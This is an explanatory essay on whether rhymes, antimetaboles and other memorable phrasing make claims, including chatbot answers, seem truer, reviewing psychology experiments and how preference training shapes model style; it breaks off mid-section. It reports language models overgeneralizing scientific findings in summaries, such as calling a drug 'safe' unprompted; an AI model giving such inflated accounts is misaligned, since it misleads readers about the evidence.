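# Memorable phrasing and the credibility of AI model outputs

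## What is the problem with a well-turned sentence from a model?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generate text that often makes claims about subjects such as medicine, history, law or boiler repair. Whether a reader believes such a claim should depend on the evidence for it, but it can also depend on the wording. Psychologists were testing this effect with rhyming proverbs in the late 1990s, more than twenty years before ChatGPT appeared.

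A chatbot asked whether it helps to write down worries before going to bed might answer, "Writing down your worries before bed may help some people fall asleep sooner." Or it might answer, "A worry written down is a worry put to bed." From the plain answer, the reader learns what to do and when, what result to look for, that the method may work only for some people, and that even this is uncertain. The quotable answer mentions sleep only through a pun and leaves out both the limit to "some people" and the doubt. Neither answer includes evidence, such as how many people the method helps, how much sooner they fall asleep, or who found this out, but the quotable one sounds like something people have known for generations. If the reader believes it more for that reason, she has learned nothing about worries or sleep that would justify the difference.

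### Content, form and unearned credibility

The content of a claim is what has to be the case for the claim to be true. Its form is the choice and arrangement of the words. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999), in *The Keats heuristic*, a psychology paper on rhyme, illustrate the difference with the saying "Woes unite foes". Replacing "foes" with "enemies" removes the rhyme but leaves the content about the same. Literary scholars had long treated content and form separately in aphorisms, which are short, self-contained general statements like this one. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh cite the critic Jonathan Culler, who traced an aphorism's effect partly to the accuracy of its meaning and partly to the pleasure of its form.

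To isolate the influence of form, a researcher can show one wording to some readers and another wording to others, ask everyone how true the claim is, and compare the averages. The phrasing effect is the difference in mean rated truth between two wordings of the same claim:

phrasing effect = mean truth rating of wording A − mean truth rating of wording B

If wording A averaged 6 on a nine-point scale and wording B averaged 5.5, the phrasing effect would be half a point.

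Readers may be right to find a claim more credible when it is well phrased, because a writer who takes care over words may also have taken care over facts. The added credibility is unearned only where it exceeds what the phrasing indicates about whether the claim is true. Suppose 60 percent of a source's well-phrased claims are true, and 50 percent of its plain ones. A reader who knows nothing else about a well-phrased claim from that source has grounds for giving it a 60 percent chance of being true. If she gives it 75 percent, the extra 15 points are unearned even if the claim turns out to be true, because she had no grounds for them when she read it.

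This calculation is less favourable to the reader when the text comes from a language model, because a model can phrase a false claim as neatly as a true one with no extra effort. If a model polishes true and false claims equally often, the two percentages in the example become equal. The wording is then no evidence that a claim is true, and any belief it adds is unjustified.

Philosophers worried about eloquence without knowledge long before machines could produce it. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates questions a teacher of rhetoric, who agrees that a rhetorician will persuade a crowd better than a physician will, even about health. Socrates concludes that the rhetorician "need not know the truth about things", and the teacher calls this a great comfort because it saves learning the other arts. Locke, in *Selections from An Essay concerning Human Understanding* (1690), tolerated ornament in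 writing meant to please. In writing meant to inform, he would have kept only "order and clearness", because he thought all other rhetorical art serves to "mislead the judgment". Plato's Socrates confines the danger to ignorant audiences, but Nietzsche, in a passage of *The Gay Science* that McGlone and Tofighbakhsh quote, observed that even the wisest people sometimes take an idea to be truer because it has a metre.

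### Rhyme, antithesis and other figures

A rhetorical figure is a recognisable pattern of wording. The table lists the main ones relevant to model output. The line about backups is invented.

| Figure | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rhyme | Repeats a stressed vowel and the sounds after it | "Haste makes waste" |
| Antithesis | Sets one thing against another | "To err is human; to forgive, divine" (Alexander Pope) |
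| Antimetabole | Repeats words in reverse order | "All for one and one for all" |
| Tricolon | Puts three parallel words, phrases or clauses in a row | "Veni, vidi, vici" (Julius Caesar) |
| Closing aphorism | Ends a paragraph or an answer with a short general statement | Advice on computer backups that finishes: "A backup nobody has tested is only a hope" |

One sentence can contain several rhetorical figures. John F. Kennedy's "Ask not what your country can do for you ..." is an antithesis because it contrasts two opposite requests, and an antimetabole because it repeats "you" and "your country" in reverse order. Unlike the other figures, a closing aphorism depends on its position. Readers expect a conclusion at the end of a paragraph, so they may take the aphorism for one even if nothing earlier in the paragraph supports it.

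In *Why ChatGPT writes like that*, the linguist Colin Gorrie notes that models tend to use the explicit kind of antithesis, with a "not" or an "isn't" in it, and imagines Pope's line as a chatbot would have written it: "Forgiveness isn't human — it's divine." He also asked Claude for a letter persuading a friend to move to another city. Claude chose Portland and praised one district as "walkable, eclectic, and full of character", a tricolon with its longest member last, as in "life, liberty, and the pursuit of happiness". Gorrie picked a handful of passages to make a point about taste, so they illustrate these habits but don't show how common they are.

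### Length, formatting, confidence and flattery

A well-phrased answer usually differs from a plainer one in other ways too. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, prints two answers to a question about sleeping better. The answer typical of an early model is one sentence long and recommends a regular bedtime, no late caffeine and a quiet, dark room. The more modern answer has a title, headings, a numbered list and bullet points, gives more advice, and suggests making "your environment boring enough that your brain gives up". If a reader trusted the modern answer more, nobody could tell from this pair whether the reason was its length, its layout, the additional advice or that one funny phrase.

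Four cues often accompany memorable phrasing: length, formatting, expressed confidence and flattery. Each can change without altering the figure of speech. Length is the amount of text, so adding three sentences of explanation to the line about the worry put to bed would make the answer longer but leave the line intact. Formatting is the layout, such as whether the line appears in bold or as a bullet point. Expressed confidence is how sure the answer sounds. "A worry written down is sometimes a worry put to bed" keeps the repetition and the pun but sounds less sure, whereas "Writing down worries definitely helps people fall asleep" sounds very sure and contains no figure of speech. Flattery is praise for the user or agreement with the user's opinions, as when an answer opens with "What a perceptive question".

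Lambert uses "style" to mean the whole manner of an answer, which is broader than its phrasing. His example is a nervous speaker who receives either blunt or warm advice before a presentation. Warmth may well affect trust, but it is a matter of tone, and a warm answer can be plainly worded.

### How an aphorism strengthens a claim

Of the four cues, confidence is the hardest to separate from phrasing, because someone tightening a sentence usually cuts the words that make it cautious first. Shortening "may help some people" to "helps", for example, changes the content as well as the form.

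Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, distinguish three ways a summary can overgeneralize a study's findings. It can replace a statement about a particular group with a generic one, which describes a whole category without a qualifier such as "some", "most" or "75 percent". It can change a result from the past tense, which limits it to the people in the study, to the present tense, which makes it seem to hold in general. Or it can turn a description into a recommendation.

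Peters and Chin-Yee's examples show how little rewriting it takes to broaden a claim. In one medical abstract, researchers reported that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. In a summary by Meta's model LLaMA 3.3 70B, dulaglutide became "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omits the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and "safe" has no counterpart in the conclusion that Peters and Chin-Yee quote. Other researchers wrote that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat, which ChatGPT changed to "does not significantly increase". In a third abstract, researchers described their results as supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet in patients with existing heart disease, but in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's version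 the diet "should be considered". Peters and Chin-Yee object to summaries that are broader than the original text, not to every broad statement, since science needs general conclusions where the evidence supports them.

They examined ordinary summaries, not sayings, but the grammar of an aphorism tends to combine all three changes. "Haste makes waste" has no "often", is in the present tense and serves as advice to slow down. The line about worries also leaves out "may" and "some people", and it turns the modest result of falling asleep sooner into an end to the worry itself.

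A reader who rates an aphorism as truer than a hedged version of the same claim seems to have made an error of logic, because the stronger claim cannot be more probable than the weaker one. If writing down worries helps people in general, it helps some people, but the reverse does not follow. An aphorism can be vague, though, which makes the error less certain. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh ask whether "Woes unite foes" requires the foes to become comrades or only to stop fighting, and whether people who are mildly annoyed with each other count as foes. A reader can settle such questions in the saying's favour, and may then be rating a weaker claim than the words suggest.

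For these reasons, comparing the hedged sentence with the quotable line from the sleep example would be a poor test of phrasing. They differ in both wording and strength of claim, so a difference in how much readers believe them could come from either. A fairer comparison for "A worry written down is a worry put to bed" would be something like "Writing down a worry settles it", which is just as sweeping but much less memorable.

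### How developers train a language model

Whether a model's polished phrasing is any guide to truth depends partly on how the model learned it. In the first stage of training, developers feed the model an enormous amount of text and adjust it to get better at predicting the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be only part of a word). To predict well, the model has to learn facts as well as the patterns of human writing, including proverbs and speeches. At this stage it continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gave one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with "George W. Bush" and then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties.

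Developers next show the model many examples of questions with good answers, so that it learns the format of a reply. Then comes preference training, which tunes the model towards responses that human or automated raters prefer. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It works as follows:

1. The model generates two or more answers to the same question.
2. A person marks which answer is better.
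3. Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score.
4. The language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty usually keeps it from drifting too far from its starting point.

The reward model, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, is itself a language model, and its purpose is to save developers from having to ask people about every answer. A common way to train one uses a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, which turns the scores r of two answers into the probability that a rater prefers A to B:

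P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores to fit the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible.

Those records contain little detail. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a simple comparison can hide how strongly the rater preferred one answer. The comparison also omits the rater's reason, so choosing an answer for its accuracy produces the same data as choosing it for a well-phrased last line. Commercial developers usually keep updating the comparisons and the reward models, which gives a preference among raters several chances to reach the finished product.

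For mathematics and programming, developers can often do without preferences, because a program can check whether the answer is right, whatever its wording. Most advice, explanations and summaries can't be checked this way, so developers increasingly use an automated judge, a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. In Constitutional AI, for instance, a model picks the better of two answers according to a written principle, such as truthfulness. The method comes from Anthropic, the company behind Claude. Anthropic says it trained Claude Sonnet 5.5 first on large and varied datasets and then towards the values in a document called Claude's constitution.

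Judges work from written instructions, which show what the writers thought to guard against. Lambert reprints an influential set from MT-Bench, a test of chatbots. Under these instructions, the judge must consider the answers' helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and disregard their order, their length and the names of the assistants. The instructions contain no warning about phrasing. Some newer instructions make good phrasing a criterion. Lambert gives the example of a rubric, a checklist written for one question, which here is a museum curator's request for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. One item on the rubric is clear and accurate information, and another is "informative and engaging language that stimulates curiosity".

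## Do well-phrased sayings seem truer than plain ones?

Including "engaging language" in a rubric would do little harm if readers judged an answer's claims separately from its wording. Psychologists have mostly used proverbs to test whether people can do that. A proverb is easy to reword by changing a word or two, few readers know of evidence for or against it, and it rarely has a known author whose reputation could sway them.

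Well-known proverbs are unsuitable for testing whether good phrasing makes a saying seem truer, because people believe familiar statements more readily. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh cite an unpublished experiment in which American students rated "Opposites attract" as more accurate than "People with divergent interests and personalities tend to be drawn to one another". The students already knew the short sentence and had never seen the long one, so the difference in ratings could have come from familiarity, length or style.

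### The rhyme experiment of 1999

For their experiment, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh picked 50 rhyming aphorisms from two dictionaries, choosing only ones that neither of them had heard before. They wrote two versions of each without the rhyme, replacing the first rhyming word with a synonym in one version and the second in the other. For example, "Woes unite foes" became "Misfortunes unite foes" and "Woes unite enemies". Twenty students then checked the sets, and the researchers kept the 30 for which every student said that they could not recall the original and saw no difference in meaning between the versions.

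Sixty other students at Lafayette College in Pennsylvania, all native speakers of English, took part in the main experiment. Each student saw one version of each of the 30 sayings, ten that rhymed and twenty that did not. They rated each saying from 1 to 9 for how easily they understood it, and again for how accurately it described human behaviour. They did not read the sayings aloud, though doing so might have made the rhymes more obvious.

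| Mean rating (1 to 9) | Rhyming original | First rhyming word replaced | Second rhyming word replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.38 | 5.15 | 5.33 |
| Ease of understanding | 7.06 | 6.83 | 7.11 |

The phrasing effect was therefore 1.23 points compared with one rewritten version and 1.05 compared with the other. The small differences in ease of understanding were not statistically significant, so the students do not seem to have preferred the rhymes for being clearer.

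At the end, all 60 students answered no when asked whether aphorisms that rhyme describe human behaviour more accurately than those that don't, and many looked puzzled to be asked. They were therefore probably not trusting rhymes deliberately. Their answers are weaker evidence that they were unaware of the rhymes' influence, because the question was about rhyming aphorisms in general, not the marks they had just given.

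### Do the statistics hold up?

McGlone and Tofighbakhsh tested whether the result would carry over to other people and to other sayings. They treated the 60 students as a sample of people in one analysis and the 30 aphorisms as a sample of sayings in the other. Each analysis produced an F value, which compares the size of a difference with the amount of unexplained variation in the ratings.

The comparison between rhyming and non-rhyming versions was clearly significant in the analysis by people, at F(1,118) = 7.54. In the analysis by sayings it was F(1,58) = 3.91, which the paper reports slightly incorrectly as p < .05. With those degrees of freedom (the numbers in brackets), the usual two-sided threshold is an F of about 4.01, and 3.91 gives a p of about .053. The evidence that the effect extends to sayings outside the list therefore just misses the conventional standard.

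But 3.91 does not fit the other published numbers either. The paper also reports an overall test by sayings, covering all three versions at once, with F(2,58) = 4.77. An overall F for three versions is the average of the F values for two separate comparisons: the rhyming version against the mean of the two rewritten ones, and the rewritten ones against each other. The rewritten versions differed by only 0.18 points, so the rhyme comparison must account for about 98 percent of the total:

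F for rhyme, by sayings ≈ 0.98 × (2 × 4.77) ≈ 9.4

The same calculation for the analysis by people gives about 18, but the paper reports 7.54. This calculation assumes that the comparisons and the overall tests used the same estimate of unexplained variation, as their matching degrees of freedom suggest. Either the paper contains a misprint, or the comparisons were calculated in a way it does not describe. If the means and the overall tests are right, the evidence is much stronger than the borderline figure suggests.

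A gap of more than a point on a nine-point scale is large for a change of one word, and later researchers have found much smaller gaps. The cognitive psychologist Jessica Love, in The American Scholar's *If It Talks Like the Truth*, called the effect "about as small as an effect can be and still be reliable", but that description fits the borderline F value better than the size of the gap.

### "Bad loaners" and other casualties

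The sayings themselves are a bigger worry than the arithmetic. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh print the full list, and some of the replacements are ones that few native speakers would choose:

- "Great spenders are bad lenders" became "Great spenders are bad loaners".
- "Fear encourages a sharp ear" became "Fear encourages sharp listening", which loses an idiom along with the rhyme.
- "Where there are no roots, there are no fruits" became "Where there is no foundation, there are no fruits", which breaks up the metaphor of the plant.
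- "Need makes for greed" became "Urgency makes for greed", which is a different claim, since a person can need something without being in a hurry.

A student who marked down one of these reworded sayings may have been reacting to the missing rhyme, or to an odd word, a lost idiom or a changed meaning. The 20 students who checked the list were asked only about familiarity and meaning, and a sentence can pass both checks and still sound wrong. The ratings for ease of understanding don't rule this out either, because a phrase like "bad loaners" is odd but easy to understand.

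Familiarity may still have had an effect too. "Ninety percent of inspiration is perspiration" closely resembles a remark usually credited to Thomas Edison. Even if the students didn't know this exact version, it would have seemed more familiar with "perspiration" than with "sweat."

### A warning to ignore the poetry

*Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), by the same two psychologists, dealt with part of this problem by also replacing a word in sayings that had never rhymed. For example, "Fools live poor to die rich" became "Fools live poor to die wealthy". If swapping a word spoils any saying, the second version should seem less accurate than the first, but it didn't. Only the sayings that lost a rhyme seemed less accurate, as when "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" became "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks". Coglode's *Rhyming statements that you hear, they are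 seen as more sincere*, a page written for marketers, gives the number of participants as 100.

*Bez alata nema posla. Efekt rime u izrekama* (Tonković and Marković, 2025), a Croatian paper whose title begins "No tools, no work", describes a caution that some participants received before they began. These participants were told to judge each statement by its content and disregard its poetic qualities, because a sentence may seem poetic without being accurate, or the reverse. An experimenter read the instructions aloud to psychology students taking part as coursework.

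The caution "attenuated" the advantage of the rhymes, according to the abstract of *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)*, while Tonković and Marković say that the advantage did not appear in the cautioned group. Both can be true if a small but not statistically significant difference remained.

This is useful evidence that the rhyme itself accounted for some of the difference in ratings. If people had rated the originals higher only because the rewritten versions made worse claims, a reminder to concentrate on the claims should not have closed the gap. But the ratings may have dropped for another reason. The reminder more or less told participants what the experimenters suspected, so students who wanted to be helpful, or to look sensible, could have marked the rhymes down without changing their minds about them.

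### The Croatian replication

Tonković and Marković repeated the 2000 study with Croatian sayings, 23 that rhymed and 27 that did not. They first asked 70 psychology students how familiar the sayings were. Both sets averaged just under 2 on a five-point scale, so they were about equally familiar. They then replaced one or two words in every saying to make a version that did not rhyme. In late 2023 they recruited people through Facebook and Instagram and analysed the answers of 153 native speakers aged 18 to 25.

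Each participant rated the accuracy of 50 sayings from 1 to 7, half in their original wording and half altered. The caution was a single sentence in bold type, an instruction to focus only on the meaning of the saying and not on its poetic or stylistic elements.

| Instruction | Rhyming original | Same saying, rhyme removed | Non-rhyming original | Same saying, word replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
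| Standard | 5.28 | 5.04 | 4.96 | 4.96 |
| With caution | 5.19 | 5.10 | 4.93 | 4.93 |

Removing a rhyme lowered the ratings, while replacing words in the other sayings made no difference. This contrast was statistically significant when both instructions were combined, F(1,151) = 5.53. Under the standard instruction, the effect was 0.24 points, or 4 percent of the scale's range, compared with about 14 percent in the 1999 American experiment.

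The table also shows why researchers need two versions of the same saying. Under the standard instruction, the rhyming originals scored 0.32 points higher than the non-rhyming originals, and 0.08 points of that difference remained after the rhymes were removed. Those sayings may have been slightly more believable even without rhyme. Researchers who compared only the originals would have attributed the whole difference to rhyme.

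The control for replacing words is good but imperfect, because rhyming words are harder to replace naturally. In one Croatian saying, roughly "Where there is will, even a bad thing gets better", *volje* ("will") rhymes with *bolje* ("better"). The altered version replaces *volje* with *motivacije* ("motivation"), a modern word in an old saying. In the non-rhyming group, "A good word costs no money" became "A good word is free", which sounds natural.

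Because the caution did not significantly change the results, Tonković and Marković conclude that the rhyme effect persists even when people are told to concentrate on meaning. Their means support a weaker conclusion. Removing the rhyme lowered a saying's average rating by only 0.09 points in the cautioned group, compared with 0.24 in the other group. With about 75 people in each group, the experiment was unlikely to distinguish a real reduction in the rhyme effect of that size from chance. They also don't report a separate test of whether the 0.09-point difference was distinguishable from zero.

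The researchers suggest several reasons why their result differed from the American one. Their caution was shorter and left out the explanation about poetic and accurate sentences, and people answering a questionnaire alone at home may have skimmed it. The effect may also be harder to remove than it appeared in the 2000 study. They recommend testing cautions of different strengths, from a discreet hint to a full explanation of the effect.

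This is the closest thing to an independent replication of the rhyme effect. Tonković and Marković knew of only three earlier studies that had directly tested rhyme against perceived accuracy, and two of those came from the psychologists who first reported the effect. Nobody seems to have published a large preregistered replication, in which researchers commit to a hypothesis and an analysis before collecting data. Without one, it is hard to know whether 4 percent or 14 percent is closer to the true figure, or whether other researchers looked for the effect, found nothing and didn't publish.

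### Reversing the words

Rhyme is rare in ordinary prose, including the prose of language models, so a figure of speech built from whole words is a more relevant test. *Beauty and truth, truth and beauty* (Kara-Yakoubian, Walker and colleagues, 2022) reported four experiments on antimetabole, which repeats words in reverse order. One example was "It's nice to be important, but it's more important to be nice", and its paraphrase ended "but it's more critical to be kind". A pilot study had checked that the antimetaboles were unfamiliar and that people judged the sentences in each pair to mean the same.

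*Expressions such as "all for one, one for all" are perceived as more accurate* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2022) reports that the first three experiments used American participants. The fourth was a laboratory experiment with students at the University of Waterloo in Canada. It also recorded how quickly they responded, for clues to why the effect occurs.

| Experiment | Participants | Pairs of sentences | Mean accuracy, antimetabole | Mean accuracy, paraphrase | Phrasing effect |
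|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 18 | 6.28 | 6.08 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 206 | 25 | 5.04 | 5.00 | 0.04 (not significant) |
| 3 | 205 | 30 | 4.76 | 4.69 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 186 | 37 | 4.85 | 4.71 | 0.14 |

The antimetaboles were rated higher in all four experiments, and the difference was statistically significant in three of them (p < .001). Such tiny differences can be significant because each experiment produced thousands of ratings.

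The gaps between the ratings of antimetaboles and paraphrases were small compared with the standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings spread around their average. In the first experiment, the gap was 0.20 points and the standard deviation was 2.21, so the gap was about 9 percent of the standard deviation. In the other three, it was between 2 and 8 percent. If the ratings in the first experiment followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen antimetabole rating would be higher than a randomly chosen paraphrase rating about 52 or 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect.

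Kara-Yakoubian does not directly explain why the second experiment failed, but the team's next step suggests that they thought the two versions were too alike. For the third experiment, they rewrote one half of each sentence instead of swapping individual words. "Little things make perfection, but perfection is no little thing" became "Small details make flawless results, but perfection is no little thing". The effect became significant, but it grew by only 0.03 points.

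The fourth experiment also counts against this explanation, since it reused sentences from the first two and found a clear effect without any stronger contrast. Chance can explain the mixed results, because some experiments of this size will miss an effect this small. Two experiments can also have consistent results even if only one is statistically significant.

Some of these paraphrases also remove more than a verbal pattern. "It's nice to be important, but it's more important to be nice" uses "important" in two senses, a person's status and how much something matters, and the pun disappears with the repetition. In the third experiment, the paraphrase makes the logic less clear. When "perfection" appears in both halves of the sentence, readers know that both are about the same thing. When the first half says "flawless results" instead, they have to decide whether "perfection" means the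 same, and they may reasonably doubt the sentence more because its halves are less clearly connected. Repeating the word makes the claim clearer as well as more pleasing, so part of this small effect may come from clarity rather than beauty.

As with rhyme, people's stated opinions did not match their ratings. Most participants said that poetic language does not make statements more accurate, but some said it does, so they agreed less than the 60 students of 1999.

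### How plain was the plain version?

Most of these experiments compared a polished saying with the same saying minus one feature. "Woes unite enemies" lacks the rhyme of "Woes unite foes" but is just as clipped and general. It reads like a botched proverb, and nobody would write it in ordinary prose.

Menninghaus, Bohrn and colleagues (2015), in *Rhetorical features facilitate prosodic processing while handicapping ease of semantic comprehension*, used a properly plain version as well. They took 30 little-known German proverbs that were short and had both rhyme and metre (a regular beat), and wrote each in four versions. Brevity and metre were so hard to separate that they treated the two as one feature. They illustrate the method with an English proverb:

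| | With rhyme | Without rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| Short, with metre | East or West, home is best | North or South, home is best |
| Longer, without metre | Whether it's in the East or West, being at home is best | Whether it's in the North or South, being at home is best |

Twenty people saw all four versions of each proverb together and chose the one they would use to get another person to act on its message. They picked the original, which had rhyme, brevity and metre, 1.9 times as often as the plain version. They picked the version with only rhyme 0.63 times as often as the plain one, and the version with only brevity and metre 0.28 times as often.

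The 1999 experiment took the rhyme out of short sayings and left the rest alone, which produces the kind of sentence the German participants liked least. They chose the full proverb nearly seven times as often as the version without rhyme, but only about twice as often as the plain one. If ratings of truth follow the same pattern, much of the gap in 1999 came from comparing good proverbs with damaged ones, and well-phrased sentences have a smaller advantage over ordinary ones than that gap suggests.

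That assumption is doubtful, because choosing a sentence to persuade someone else is different from believing it, and seeing four versions together draws more attention to the wording than normal reading does. Menninghaus and colleagues had first asked people to rate the persuasive power of the proverbs one after another, but the results were inconclusive. They note that, according to classical rhetoric, a proverb persuades when it is a rare highlight in a suitable context, but not when it appears in a long series without context. Nearly all of these experiments presented sayings in such a series, whereas an aphorism that closes an otherwise plain chatbot answer is much closer to a rare highlight in context.

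Rewriting a saying in truly plain language can also change its claim. Menninghaus and colleagues sometimes lengthened the proverbs by adding words such as "often". One German proverb means roughly that where there is money and property, there is no courage. In the plain version, owning a lot of money and property often makes people averse to risk, which is a more cautious and precise claim.

Another group of 20 German participants rated how easy each version was to understand, and they found the plain versions clearly easier than the other three. In the 1999 study of American students, removing the rhyme had made no difference to comprehension. Menninghaus and colleagues attributed this to the earlier study changing only one feature of sentences that contained several.

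### Slogans, verse and a murder trial

McGlone and Tofighbakhsh thought that their finding applied well beyond old sayings. Their example was defence lawyer Johnnie Cochran's line to the jury in O.J. Simpson's murder trial: "If the gloves don't fit, you must acquit". Journalists had focused on how easy the line was to remember. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh argued that its elegance also hid a bad argument, since the jury had to consider all of the evidence and not only the gloves. They may be right about the argument, but the verdict can't show whether the rhyme swayed the jury, because the jurors had also heard months of testimony and no second jury heard the same line without the rhyme.

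Advertising offers better evidence, because researchers can test a slogan in two versions. *Rhyme As Reason in Commercial and Social Advertising* (Filkukova and Klempe, 2013) tested both commercial slogans and public campaigns this way. According to Tonković and Marković's summary, people found the rhyming slogans more original, easier to remember, more persuasive and more credible than the non-rhyming ones. But the difference in credibility was no longer significant when the questionnaire concentrated on the content of the slogans. This fits with the American caution, which also worked by directing people to the content.

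Rhyme may also make a sentence seem more meaningful. In *Rhyme as reason*, Blohm, Dera and Willems (2023) gave 54 people 48 couplets of Dutch verse, each either in its original form or with the first rhyming word replaced, so that both versions ended in the same way. One couplet, meaning "What nobody can know, I cannot measure", rhymes *weten* ("know") with *meten* ("measure"), and the altered version replaces *weten* with *kennen*, another Dutch verb for knowing. Readers rated the rhyming couplets as more meaningful (p = .019), but people can find a line meaningful without thinking it true, and the researchers did not ask whether readers believed the couplets.

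### Sentences with almost no content

Some sentences sound impressive but mean almost nothing. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, collected statements made by randomly combining buzzwords into grammatical sentences, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". In the first of their four studies, 280 students rated the profundity of ten such statements on a five-point scale. The average was 2.6, between "somewhat profound" and "fairly profound".

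These ratings do not measure the effect of phrasing. That would require comparing each sentence with a plain one that has the same content, and nobody can write a plain version of "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". The students were also rating profundity rather than truth, and some may have assumed that the writer meant something by the sentence.

The study is more informative about differences between people, which the averages for rhymes and antimetaboles don't show. Those who found the random statements profound tended to rely more on intuition and to hold more supernatural beliefs. These links were weaker for ordinary wise sayings, such as "A wet person does not fear the rain", and for mundane facts, such as "Newborn babies require constant attention". An average phrasing effect of a tenth of a point could mean that good phrasing sways every reader slightly, or that it sways a few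 readers a great deal and most not at all.

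## Why might good phrasing make a claim feel true?

The experiments with rhyme and antimetabole show roughly how much wording can shift belief, but not why. Psychologists offer three main explanations. Readers may mistake how easily they take in a sentence, or how much they enjoy it, for a sign that it is true. Or they may remember the sentence because it is well phrased, then believe it when they see it again because it is familiar.

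| Explanation | What experiments should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Ease | The wordings that seem truer are also easier to read or understand |
| Pleasure | The wordings that seem truer are also more beautiful, even if they are harder to understand |
| Memory | Wording makes little difference on a first reading and more once people have met the line again |

### Ease mistaken for truth

Processing fluency is the felt ease of reading, understanding or recalling something. Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, a review of research on consumers, list many things that affect it, including the contrast between print and background, the legibility of handwriting, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent. None of these has any bearing on whether a particular statement is true. According to the fluency explanation,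 they affect belief all the same:

1. Some feature of a sentence makes it easy to process.
2. The reader feels the ease but doesn't notice where it comes from.
3. She has learned from experience that true statements tend to be easier to process than false ones.
4. She therefore takes the ease as a sign of truth and rates the sentence as truer.

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether statements seem truer when their print is easier to read. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", which a reader can understand without knowing whether they are true. Half were about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. The statements appeared on a white screen, some in blue or red, which stood out clearly, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students judged the fainter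 statements true about as often as expected by chance, and the clearer ones more often. The effect was small, about 13 percent of a standard deviation.

Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, focused on the third step. He reasoned that if people have learned to link ease with truth, it should be possible to teach them the opposite. Antes, Schwan and Huff (2025) summarise his experiments in *Processing of veracity cues*. He first confirmed that people judged high-contrast statements true more often than low-contrast ones. In a later experiment, he added a training phase in which the high-contrast statements were mostly false and the low-contrast ones mostly true. After this training, people tended to judge low-contrast statements true more often than high-contrast ones.

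*Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* (Vogel, Silva and colleagues, 2020) describes another of Unkelbach's experiments, in which participants again learned that clear print went with falsehood. They were then tested on a different kind of ease, repetition, by judging a mixture of new statements and statements they had already seen. People normally rate repeated statements as truer, but these participants rated them as less likely to be true. Nobody had taught them anything about repetition, so they seem to have applied the lesson to ease in general.

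Vogel and colleagues also describe a later experiment that limits this conclusion. Participants had the same training with print, but the test varied both print and repetition. They distrusted statements in clear print but still trusted repeated ones. People can apparently tell two kinds of ease apart when they feel both at once.

### Are well-phrased sentences easier?

Researchers often list rhyme, along with clear print and repetition, as something that makes a statement easier to process, but the evidence for rhyme is weaker. The American students in the 1999 study believed the rhyming sayings more but did not rate them any easier to understand. The fluency explanation could still be right if rhyme makes the sound of a sentence easier to process, because a question about understanding would not measure that.

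Menninghaus and colleagues, whose German proverbs appeared in the last section, built their 2015 study around this distinction. They expected poetic form to make meaning harder to grasp, because rhyme and a regular beat limit the choice of words and can force an odd word order, and brevity leaves the reader to supply missing words. They also expected these features to make the sound easier to process, and the sentence therefore more attractive. Separate groups of people rated ease, beauty and succinctness, so that no one would guess the researchers wanted to connect them.

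As expected, a proverb with only rhyme added, or only brevity and metre, was rated about as hard to understand as one with all three. The researchers had 27 people rate succinctness, using a German word that also suggests leaving a strong impression. Versions with all three features scored highest, followed by those with only rhyme, those with only brevity and metre, and those with none. Another 20 people rated the rhyming versions as more beautiful, but brevity and metre made no clear difference to beauty overall.

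Menninghaus and colleagues conclude that the gain in ease of sound outweighed the loss in ease of meaning. But they acknowledge that they had no objective measure of ease of sound. They inferred it from ratings of beauty and succinctness, which people could have given for other reasons. *Sounds Funny?* (Menninghaus, Bohrn and colleagues, 2014), an earlier study by the same team, comes closer to measuring it. It varied rhyme and metre in humorous couplets and found that both made processing faster. The two studies may have found opposite results because one used jokes in verse and the other used compressed old proverbs. For the proverbs, ease of understanding does not explain why good phrasing might make a claim seem truer, since the plain versions were easier to understand.

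### Concrete verbs, "more" and "less"

Researchers can also test the fluency explanation with ordinary sentences, by changing the wording slightly without adding rhyme or rhythm. In 2010 the psychologists Hansen and Wänke reported that people believed trivia more when the wording was concrete. One pair was "The poet C. Dickens wrote the play Miss Sara Sampson" and the less concrete "The play Miss Sara Sampson is by the poet C. Dickens". (Both are false, since Gotthold Ephraim Lessing wrote the play.) The idea was that an action verb such as "wrote" brings to mind a vivid scene that seems easy to check. If concrete sentences are also easier to process, the fluency explanation predicts the same result.

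The original experiment had only 46 participants. In *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons (2019) repeated it with about five times as many people in each of two samples, one tested in person and one online. They settled their methods and analysis in advance, consulted Hansen about the materials, and removed any statement that a participant claimed to know the answer to.

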